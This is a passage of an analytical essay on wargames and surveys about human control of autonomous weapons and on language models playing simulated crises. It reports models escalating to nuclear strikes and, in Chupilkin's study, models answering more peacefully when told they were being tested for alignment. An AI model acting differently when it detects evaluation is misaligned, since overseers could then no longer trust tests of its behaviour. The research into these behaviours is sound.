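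The AI game included combat vehicles that a person drives and fires by remote control, and others that are fully autonomous. Tarraf and colleagues tried to give each type realistic strengths and weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming. The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, and opponents could easily exploit them.

A commander who keeps losing remotely operated vehicles in this way has an obvious reason to want autonomous ones. The same pressure has led Ukraine and Russia to put terminal guidance on drones. An army might prefer human approval and still give it up, because the enemy attacks the radio link needed for approval.

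The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it might seem, because the vehicles it compared differed both in how they were driven and in who decided to fire. Remote driving requires a constant video link, whereas approving a shot may require only a picture and a short reply. A vehicle that drives itself but waits for human permission to fire would suffer less from jamming than a remotely operated one. The experiment's summary compares only remotely operated, fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, so it leaves out this compromise, which matters most for human control.

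Crewed vehicles also avoided the disadvantages of remote control, so an army could respond to jamming by keeping soldiers in its vehicles. But that would risk the soldiers' lives, and robots are mainly meant to prevent that. In the game, players generally used the robots as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. A robot sent to draw fire so that the enemy reveals its position doesn't necessarily need permission to shoot back.

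As in the deterrence game, the rules determined much of the result. If they had made jamming less effective, or autonomous vehicles worse at telling enemies from friends, the remotely operated vehicles would have done better. Tarraf and colleagues wanted to show that such games can help soldiers and engineers agree on what a new system should do, rather than to predict a battle. In their discussions, the players identified limitations that a system's designers would have to fix before commanders were likely to accept it. These discussions also changed how the players used the vehicles during the game, so even experienced people may not know in advance how much they would trust a robot.

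### Human control at each step of an attack

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asked experts where they would place human control. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants came from 75 countries, far more than in any other study of this kind, and included technical, military and legal experts. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the others.

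The exercises covered only the tactical part of an attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues left out decisions to develop or buy a weapon, the legal review, the earlier stage when commanders set rules and approve targets, and decision-support systems used for planning. Participants discussed four scenarios in a land war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether its location was known, whether people were inside it, and how much danger civilians faced.

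For each step of the attack, the experts chose one of four levels of control: full direct control by an operator, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human supervision. They did this first in general terms, then again for each scenario.

| Step | What happens | The experts' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | The weapon finds the target, identifies it and follows it | Most open to autonomy; legal experts wanted a human in the loop where civilians were at greater risk |
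| Target | Final checks on risk, rules of engagement and law | More human control where civilians were at risk; looser control acceptable to all groups where they were not |
| Engage | The weapon attacks, or someone calls off the attack | Strictest control in most scenarios |
| Assess | Someone or something evaluates the damage and considers another attack | Widest range of views; military experts more open to autonomy than the others |

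The "engage" step corresponds to the release gate. The target gate has no exact equivalent, because a person could choose a specific target while the weapon is tracking it or during the final checks. The general pattern resembles that in the armaments centre's survey, where American soldiers said they were more comfortable with a machine finding a target than attacking one.

The exceptions were cases where the target's location was known and there was little or no danger to civilians. There, the experts' views on the "engage" step split almost equally among all four levels of control, so roughly a quarter of the answers must have favoured an attack without human supervision. But when a target's location is known, a person has often already chosen it, so a weapon that attacks it without supervision might be no more autonomous than an ordinary guided missile. The experts who gave these answers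 may not have been accepting weapons that search for their own targets.

The three professions also disagreed in a consistent way. Where civilians were at higher risk, legal experts tended to want full direct control of the final checks, while technical and military experts would also accept a machine that did the checks and asked a human to confirm them. The experiments on automation bias suggest one possible reason for the legal experts' preference, since people may confirm a machine's checks too readily.

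### What if the weapon loses contact?

Some military experts in the UNIDIR exercises thought that autonomous weapons' ability to keep fighting without a communications link was an important advantage. Others saw the loss of contact as a reason for caution, because a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing and could not intervene.

The legal experts considered human approval or supervision acceptable in some circumstances, but they assumed that the human could always communicate with the weapon. When that was impossible, they wanted technical and military measures to stop the weapon from breaking the law. In modern wars, capable opponents can jam communications just when the weapon is most useful, so a legal opinion based on constant communication is little help in those cases.

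A weapon that loses its communications link can remain useful without being free to attack on its own. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe what a military drone does today when it loses contact. It starts a countdown, flies to an agreed area if the link does not return, waits there, and then goes home or lands at a chosen spot. Designers could give an armed drone a similar default, so that without a link it may search and navigate but not attack. Attacks would still need human approval during jamming, but the enemy would then know that jamming prevents attacks and would jam more.

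The exercises had no opponent to exploit such a rule. The scenarios also gave no information about the enemy's abilities or the participants' own forces, and some experts complained that they needed this to judge how much autonomy to allow. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions, not to collect statistically meaningful data. The experts also assumed that technology would improve only gradually over the following five to ten years, and many described AI as brittle outside the conditions it was trained for. People making the same judgments today might allow more autonomy, or less if they have seen enough failures.

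Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that a system that performs every step without human control or supervision is not feasible, desirable or legal. Few experts chose that combination, but it is an extreme one. The conclusion does not cover a loitering munition that finds and attacks its own target under human supervision after a commander authorises the mission, or most of the weapons that militaries are likely to buy next.

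### Games of 2025 and 2026

Newer games have mostly tested AI in jobs other than firing a weapon. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries took part in a game in which AI was set up to act as the adversary, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored how long-range underwater drones could help the United States in a conflict over Taiwan. It found them useful for surveillance, clearing mines and swarming attacks in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait and not decisive. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so underwater drones may be out of contact for long periods. Future games could usefully test what players would let these drones attack without human approval.

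The US Army War College has run games to see how officers use AI as a planning aid. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe one played in July 2025 during a course for officers who serve on the staff of a large Army command. The organisers first discouraged a team from using Donovan, an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because of problems in earlier games. When the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

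Donovan recommended a plan that looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In another War College exercise that month, students responding to a Chinese cyber attack readily departed from the machine's first suggestion and proposed a much less aggressive policy. The group in the planning game, by contrast, had trouble letting go of the machine's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, and neither group was approving an attack. Still, the planning game suggests that automation bias may persist through a discussion among several officers, at least for a time. The laboratory experiments tested people one by one, so they did not show whether colleagues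 would correct each other sooner.

The US Army held the exercise most relevant to wartime approvals in May 2026, though it concerned computer networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, executives from 14 technology companies discussed a scenario set in 2027. In it, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war, and an enemy's AI repeatedly attacks Army networks, adapting faster than human defenders can respond.

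Afterwards, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, since the Army might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said his staff would work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents, software that can carry out tasks by itself. The continuum would help the Army decide when to let agents take high-stakes actions that only humans may take today.

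This is the clearest statement from officials that they might relax human control under pressure, but it concerns defending their own networks. An agent that wrongly disconnects an Army server causes a problem that someone can usually fix, unlike a weapon that kills the wrong people. Many practitioners still seem wary, since 67% of those in the 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology would propose a red line against autonomous cyber operations. The officials' conclusion was also hard to avoid, because the exercise assumed that attacks arrive faster than humans can respond, which makes it impractical for a human to approve each response.

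### Do players drop approval under pressure?

Militaries seem likely to require human approval in peacetime and drop it when missiles are in the air or jamming has cut communications. A wargame could test this only if it let players set a weapon's autonomy, varied the time pressure or communications, and recorded whether players changed their settings in response.

| Game | Could players set autonomy? | What varied? |
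|---|---|---|
| RAND deterrence game | Yes, during the conflict | The conflict escalated in a single game |
| Stanford game | Yes, in the first round | Accuracy, crew training and China's later response |
| CSIS games | No | Knowledge of the rival's AI |
| RAND tactical experiment | Players chose how to use each type of vehicle | A baseline game and one with AI |
| UNIDIR exercises | Yes, on paper and for each step | Type of target and danger to civilians |
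| War College games | No | Not a controlled comparison |
| Army cyber exercise | Participants discussed it | Nothing; the scenario was always wartime |

None of these games meets all the conditions. The RAND deterrence game comes closest because players could change the settings during the conflict, but RAND attributes such changes to signalling, not lack of time. A player who wants to show restraint might even reduce a weapon's autonomy as a crisis gets worse. The RAND tactical experiment included jamming, but its published findings cover how well the vehicles fought, not how much authority players wanted to give them.

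The UNIDIR experts changed their answers with the circumstances. Most clearly, they demanded more human control when civilians were in danger. A military could follow that rule in both peace and war, allowing a lot of autonomy against warships on the open sea and very little in a city, however urgent the battle.

In Keating's session, the groups kept a human in the loop as war approached. This is the only direct evidence against the guess, but their caution is also consistent with it, because the United States and China were not yet at war and avoiding escalation was still one of the players' aims. Once a full war has started, a misfire can no longer cause one, so the best argument for waiting would be much weaker.

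Wargames are expensive, so they are usually run only a few times and with uncontrolled variables, as War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* points out. Still, the Stanford game could test the effect of pressure with only modest changes. The organisers could tell half the teams that jamming had cut the link between the ships and their commanders, and could ask every team to set the weapon's autonomy again in a final round, after the first Chinese missiles had hit the carrier.

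## Can language models replace human players in such games?

The evidence so far suggests that language models can replace human players only in part. In the Stanford game, language models from 2023 and 2024 chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as human experts did, and chose the rest at different rates. In a 2026 comparison, newer models made the same choice as human players at most 54% of the time. Most other studies of models in simulated wars had no human players to compare them with.

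Researchers want to use language models as players because human experts are few and expensive. Suppose a quarter of teams in the Stanford game would allow automatic fire with good communications, and half would allow it under jamming. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need almost 60 teams for each version, or about 500 people in all. According to War on the Rocks, models can play hundreds of games in hours, whereas dozens of human games take months. Models can also write out their reasoning before every move, although that text may not reflect what produced the decision.

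### How a simulated game runs

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed a game that later researchers have copied. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers tell a model that it makes military and foreign-policy decisions for one of eight invented nations. They describe the nations' histories and aims and list 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They do not reveal that the crisis is simulated.
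2. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then picks up to three actions and any messages to other nations. Copies of the same model play the other seven.
3. A separate model does the adjudication by summarising what the actions led to.
4. The researchers' program adds the results to the next day's briefing, and the game continues for 14 days.
5. Afterwards, the researchers sort the actions into six levels of severity and give each one points.

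The points follow a formula, in which x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation:

points = 2ˣ − 4

A peace negotiation therefore scores −2, a non-violent escalation 12 and a nuclear attack 60. On this scale, thirty peace negotiations cancel out one nuclear attack, and few people would describe a crisis that way. Rivera and colleagues also calculated the results on two other scales, but any single escalation score depends on how the actions are weighted.

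### Models and experts in the Stanford game

Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same Taiwan crisis scenario as their human teams. A single model played all six members of a team. It received the briefing and a description of each player, including age, gender and profession. It then wrote a discussion between the players and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

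| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by humans, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Did the weapon's accuracy affect choices? | No | No | No | No |
| Did the crew's training? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Did China's later response? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aggressive in round two after de-escalating in round one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

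The first row probably overstates the agreement. It counts actions for which Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could easily have missed real differences.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets while a human decided when to fire. Predictions based on GPT-4 would therefore have overstated the experts' willingness to hand over target selection. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to choose fully automatic fire and to shoot at Chinese vessels. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

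The players' backgrounds made no significant difference to any model's choices, even when Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated discussions were also much too polite. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony".

These discussions nevertheless changed the outcome. When the models stated a decision without a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the human teams. Writing a discussion first brought them closer to the human level, but pushed GPT-4o above it. All three models also chose more actions after a discussion, moving further from the human average, and were less likely to leave the AI weapon unused. Part of the rise in aggressiveness may come from how the researchers measured it. They subtracted the number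 of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, so a team that chooses more actions can score higher without being more warlike. Even so, the format of the answer affected how much authority the models gave the weapon.

### A more cautious GPT-4

George Mason University adapted the Stanford scenario for a game in December 2023, in which GPT-4 appeared much more cautious. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two committees of nine senior US officials, one played by people and the other entirely by GPT-4. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

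The human committee authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded American destroyer. It later ordered cyber operations against Chinese forces and prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait, recalling how the US Navy escorted tankers during the Iran-Iraq war. GPT-4 ordered the fleet to act only in self-defence and relied mostly on diplomacy. The China team backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it seized two small Taiwanese islands in preparation for an invasion.

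This single game can't establish that human aggression deterred China. The China players were Americans and were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, and the committee had also decided not to defend the two islands. GPT-4 sometimes ignored questions, and the staff did not repeat them because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

The caution may partly reflect how the staff used GPT-4. They asked it for each official's view and then for a joint recommendation, apparently without having it write out a debate. At Stanford, GPT-4 was milder when it did not write one. The lists GPT-4 gave the staff included useful ideas that the humans had missed, such as evacuation plans, and the human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted them. This supports giving a committee an AI assistant more than it supports replacing the committee.

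### Newer models against students

Another comparison used more recent models but less experienced people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, the same material that graduate students at US universities had used in four crisis simulations. Each group of students had represented one country or organisation and chosen one economic, one security and one political action per round.

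In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, they did so 16% to 33% of the time. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did little or no better than chance in the second round. Agreement fell partly because the scenario that produced the most agreement, about an American wildfire, had only one round.

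It is unclear how often two groups of students would have agreed, and a model can hardly be expected to predict students' choices more often than that. The players were also students, not officers or officials, and the scenarios covered broad crises rather than authority over weapons. Still, the result is no evidence that newer models have closed the gap that Lamparth and colleagues found, particularly after a game's opening.

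### Do models escalate more than people?

Studies in which models play only against each other have attracted more attention, mainly because the models sometimes use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start, and none reduced tensions significantly over the game's 14 days. In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions.

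These tendencies were easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced the model's average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But since one short instruction more than halved the score, the original score can't be a fixed property of the model, let alone a guide to what people would do.

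*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

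At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond the action it had chosen. The models never picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. They had little reason to, because under the rules the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

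Time pressure may have weakened GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. The scenarios also differed between the two sets of games, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The other two models reacted differently, and nothing indicates which of the three, if any, resembles a human commander.

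Later experiments show how much depends on the wording:

- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crises, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. When the researchers asked the same question about a crisis five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.
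- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch against an opponent that could not retaliate. With victory already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. Five other models usually launched in any language.
- Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

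Chupilkin's result complicates the use of language models as players, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is in an experiment. Human players also know that a wargame isn't real, but researchers can at least ask them in the debrief how that affected their decisions.

None of this establishes that models are more warlike than people. Rivera and colleagues note that humans tend to be more cautious in similar games, but those games had different rules. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, lists the lack of a direct human comparison among its limitations and proposes having students or experts play the same game.

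### Is a game without people still a wargame?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat such simulations as wargames. In their view, a wargame exists to draw out human judgement. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and the debrief lets them explain how they reached their decisions. A game between models instead provides data about models. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because the writing on nuclear strategy used to train them covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. They would rather use AI to support human games by drafting scenarios, answering players' requests for information and searching transcripts for patterns.

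League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, make the case for AI players in an article for War on the Rocks. They agree that games between models reveal little about how humans would fight. But they expect teams of humans and AI to make more of the strategic decisions in future, which would make the AI's behaviour worth studying too. They also argue that AI players should be compared with real human players, who are flawed, rather than with perfect ones.

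League and Dawson's trial casts doubt on the idea that models escalate by nature. In two versions of a border crisis between nuclear powers, AI players set their own aims and avoided war. Nuclear attacks began only in a third version, when the organisers gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the link between an assigned objective and escalation as a hypothesis. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

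Running more games does not solve the main problem, as they acknowledge. The result of a simulation, taken as an estimate of human behaviour, has three parts:

model's average = human average + bias + random error

Running a model more times reduces random error but not bias. Suppose that 20% of all possible human teams would allow automatic fire, while a model does so in 40% of games. A thousand runs of the model would give about 40%, with a margin of error of three points. A sample of 48 human teams would give about 20%, which is much closer to the truth despite the wider margin of 11 points.

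League and Dawson therefore want to calibrate AI players against something outside the model, such as mathematically optimal play, historical crises or human players. History is a difficult test because models may simply repeat it. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Payne also considers calibration against human reasoning essential. Only comparison with human players can test how well a model predicts what people will authorise, because a commander's decision may be neither optimal nor like any in the past.

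### What simulated players can show about adoption

The escalation studies covered decisions about war and nuclear weapons, but not whether a weapon should fire without human approval. The Stanford game included that question, but its models are now old and their answers depended on whether they wrote a discussion first. Such simulations therefore provide almost no direct evidence about which approvals a defence ministry would keep.

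The models' failure to reflect players' backgrounds is a particular weakness in these games. In the United Nations exercises, lawyers wanted more human control than military experts did, and a ministry's policy presumably comes from arguments between such people. A model that makes the same decision for a team of pacifists as for a team of sociopaths can't reproduce those arguments. Newer models may do better, but the students' simulations did not test this.

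Models could still be useful for choosing which human games to run. Organisers could test hundreds of combinations of jamming, time pressure and danger to civilians on models, then invite officers to play the few that changed the models' decisions most. The models could be too aggressive overall, but they would need to respond to changes in the scenario as people do. The Stanford results suggest that this is a separate skill from matching people's individual actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most individual actions, yet it was the only model to react to the crew's training, which had no detectable effect on the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fitted the human pattern on all three changes, but two of those changes had no detectable effect on the experts, so a model that gave the same answers regardless of the briefing would have matched them on those two as well.

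## How much weight can a survey or a wargame bear?

Most surveys and wargames about autonomous weapons are good evidence that an opinion or reaction exists but poor evidence of how common it is. A few short calculations show how poor that evidence is, using only facts that researchers usually publish: how many people took part, how the organisers found them, and how many times they ran the game.

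### The margin of error and what it leaves out

Take the 56% of US practitioners who would propose a red line against lethal autonomy without human authorisation. If the 111 respondents were a random sample of all such practitioners, the usual formula would give the margin of error, where p is the share and n is the number of respondents:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/111) ≈ 0.092

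The multiplier 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share. Here the range runs from 47% to 65%, so even a random sample of 111 could not establish that most practitioners want this red line. For the 96% who want humans to decide on nuclear use, the margin is under four points, so a random sample would establish majority support.

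The margin of error for the 56% may be slightly wider, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated each percentage from only the people who gave a valid answer to that question. If only 90 people had answered the question behind the 56%, the margin would be about ten percentage points.

The formula covers only the error that comes from drawing a sample at random, and the researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) as calling a margin of sampling error "misleading" for an opt-in sample. AAPOR (2016) is less strict and lists the formula among four common ways to describe the precision of samples that are not random. The formula is harmless as a minimum estimate of the error, as long as nobody mistakes it for the total.

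Non-response alone could produce a much larger error. The researchers sent 350 invitations, and 239 people did not complete the survey. About 62 of the 111 who did would propose the red line. If none of the 239 would propose it, the share among everyone invited would be 18%, and if all of them would, it would be 86%. Neither extreme is believable, but a moderate difference could still remove the majority. If 40% of the missing people favoured the red line, the share among all 350 would be 45%. These figures also do not account for the fact that the 350 were people whom the researchers or their contacts knew.

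Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend that election pollsters report a total margin that includes such errors. They start from the mean square error, which combines random error and bias:

mean square error = (standard error)² + (bias)²

The standard error of the 56% is 4.7 points. If recruitment added a bias of 10 points, the combined error (the square root of the sum of the two squares) would be about 11 points. A hundred times as many respondents, recruited the same way, would only reduce it to about 10.

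This is why Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, are wrong to describe the 100-odd respondents in the survey's foreword as "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". A sample of any size can be overly biased.

A convenience sample is more reliable for comparing answers than for estimating how many people hold a view. The same people answered about nuclear use and lethal autonomy, so a general enthusiasm for restrictions would raise both figures and partly cancel out in the 40-point gap between them. Because Lushenko's study used random assignment, recruitment cannot explain why its war college officers trusted the more precise weapons more, although it can limit which other officers the result applies to.

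### Questions, sponsors and conduct

Details in a question can change survey results by more than the margin of error. In Horowitz's 2016 study, Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell by 21 points when the weapons were described as protecting soldiers and outperforming the alternative. A reader can test a survey question by asking which weapons it would forbid. If two sensible people would give different lists, the percentage combines answers to different questions. A better question would specify the human approval required and the drawback of requiring it, such as "Should a person have to approve each target, even when jamming would then prevent the attack?"

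Respondents also react to what comes before a question. In the practitioner survey, both the order of the sections and the fixed order of the options may have affected the answers. If respondents answered the sections in their lettered order, they estimated the chances of humans losing control of AI and of an AI catastrophe shortly before they chose their red lines, which could easily have made them more cautious. Shuffling the options would have evened out any advantage of being near the top of the list, and giving half the respondents the warfare section first would have measured the effect of the earlier questions.

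Sixteen of the 111 respondents answered in an interview, where people may give the answer that sounds responsible. In the most extreme case, if all 16 chose the red line only because someone was listening, the share among the other 95 would be 48%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider a substantial effect on the overall results unlikely, and they are probably right, but 16 answers could still determine whether a majority chose the red line.

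A sponsor can influence a survey without changing any answers, by affecting which questions are asked, who agrees to take part and which findings the summary puts first. Readers can check whether the researchers published the full list of options and the results for questions the summary left out. The institute did fairly well on this, since its appendices contain additional results and the rules for correcting faulty answers.

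Survey answers only state preferences, even when the question is clear and the respondent is honest. Respondents can propose a red line without risking the loss of a ship, as a commander who follows it may have to. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames are more realistic than surveys in this respect because players' decisions have consequences. To measure the gap between stated preferences and decisions in a game, researchers could ask officers which approvals they would insist on, then put the same officers in a game some months later. The 56% figure for practitioners also doesn't mean the rule has a 56% chance of being adopted, because a ministry makes one decision and the few senior people who make it may disagree with the majority.

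### How many plays are enough?

Suppose ten groups play a crisis game independently and none lets a weapon fire automatically. It is tempting to conclude that such groups almost never would. But if the true rate is r, the chance that ten groups in a row decline is (1 − r)¹⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

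About a quarter of all such groups might allow automatic fire, and ten plays could still miss every one of them. The same calculation works for any number of plays:

| Plays in which the event never happened | Highest true rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |

For more than about ten plays, dividing three by the number of plays gives nearly the same answer.

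A single play therefore gives almost no information about how often an event happens. If the event did not happen, its true rate could be anything up to 95%, and if it did, the rate could be anything down to 5%. The RAND game in which autonomous systems caused unintended escalation shows that this can happen under RAND's rules, but not whether it would happen in one game out of twenty or in nearly all of them.

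The plays also have to be independent. In Keating's session, every group kept a human in the loop, but the groups attended the same event and heard the same briefing. If the organisers described the weapon in a way that made people nervous, that could have swayed every group. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different organisers had briefed them in different cities.

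### When a hundred players count as forty

Players on the same team are not independent either. They hear the same arguments and often defer to the same confident colleague, so a second answer from a team adds less information than an answer from a stranger. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a team, and ρ (rho) measures how alike teammates' answers are. ρ is 0 if teammates' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, and 1 if teammates always agree. For 100 players in teams of four with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Dividing 100 by 2.5 gives 40, so these players provide about as much information as 40 people who answered separately.

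When each team makes a joint decision, the sample size is the number of teams. The Stanford game had 214 players but only 48 observations of the orders they recommended, one from each team. If the organisers had asked every player privately, and the correlation between teammates' answers (ρ) had been 0.5, the 214 answers would have been equivalent to about 78 independent answers.

Clustering reduces the effective sample size most when groups are large. CSIS put its 29 players in two rooms. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be about 2.4, and the 29 players would count as roughly 12 independent ones. That still overstates the evidence, because each version of the game was played in only one room. No formula can separate a persuasive player's influence on one room from an effect of the intelligence estimate, so organisers need to run each version in several rooms.

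The correction also applies to surveys that recruit by recommendation, since people tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do. If the US practitioners came in clusters of three with ρ = 0.2, the 111 responses would count as about 79 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from nine percentage points to eleven.

### Scenarios, adjudicators and Americans playing China

Running a wargame more times does not help if the game itself pushes players towards an outcome. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, point out that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. People who have set aside a day for a crisis game want to do something in it. A president can wait a week to see whether a confrontation eases, but a game fails if everyone waits. This bias probably makes escalation look more common than it would be in a real crisis, and it may also make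 players more willing to switch on a new weapon.

Every scenario also contains a "road to war", the events that lead to the first decision. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, questions whether findings from one road to war would hold for another. A hundred repetitions of the Stanford game, with its militia boats, would not show what players would allow against missiles. Lawfare's *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) warns against reusing military games for political questions such as deterrence and the control of escalation, because those questions need different information. A game about whether an invasion fleet can cross the strait has to model the missiles accurately, while a game about whether Beijing would back down has to reflect what its leaders know and fear, which is much harder to find out.

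A wargame's adjudicators may influence it as much as the players do. Tecott, who was teaching at the US Naval War College when she wrote, describes them as often working under time pressure and out of sight, with their own teaching and research goals. They sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want. An instructor who wants students to leave with a healthy fear of nuclear escalation has a reason to let a small clash escalate, and a researcher who later finds the game in an archive could mistake that escalation for evidence of how the players would have acted without the instructor's influence.

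Sponsors may also have reasons to favour a particular result. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game* (2023), from Stanford's Hoover Institution, mentions organisations that changed a game's rules to influence the outcome or leaked results that suited them. In games about autonomous weapons, the rules for jamming, misidentification and reaction time need checking. An organiser can make human approval look hopeless by deciding that enemy missiles arrive in ten seconds. Tecott suggests drawing on campaign analysis, which uses explicit models of military operations, to work out what happens between moves instead of making rough guesses. Organisers could then put the same moves through two plausible sets of rules and see whether the result changes.

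The players' nationality matters most when they play another country. In George Mason University's game, Americans played China and decided when it would back down. They might have assumed that Chinese leaders reason as Americans do, or they might have played the ruthless opponent they had read about. These mistakes would bias the result in opposite directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct for them. Keating's Washington group had the same problem when its members, playing Chinese generals, decided to keep a human in the loop. Their choice is some evidence of how people in Washington think about letting a machine decide to fire, but very little evidence of what the Chinese military would do.

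The problem also affects the American side of a game, because its players react to moves that other Americans invented. CSIS scripted the rival's moves so that they would not vary from one "enemy" player to another, but the script then contained the organisers' own idea of an enemy. An article in War on the Rocks recommends comparing an opponent's surprising moves with that country's doctrine and past behaviour, or asking a wider group of experts how plausible they are, both of which cost little compared with the game.

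### Can a wargame be an experiment?

Some researchers think that better design can solve many of these problems. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation wargames*, proposed combining games with experimental methods from the social sciences, and using cheap digital tools to collect data from large numbers of players. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, write that this requires organisers to run at least two versions of a game that differ in only one respect, assign players to them at random, repeat each version many times, and publish the design so that others can repeat it. They write that a game played once is at best "a" potential future.

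Their own example is SIGNAL, a game about nuclear weapons with table-top, board and online versions. Cards determine which weapons each player has, so the researchers could give low-yield nuclear weapons to only some players. They found some support for the theory that having such weapons makes nuclear use more likely. The same design would suit studying autonomous weapons, with a card that allows automatic fire or one that cuts the communications link.

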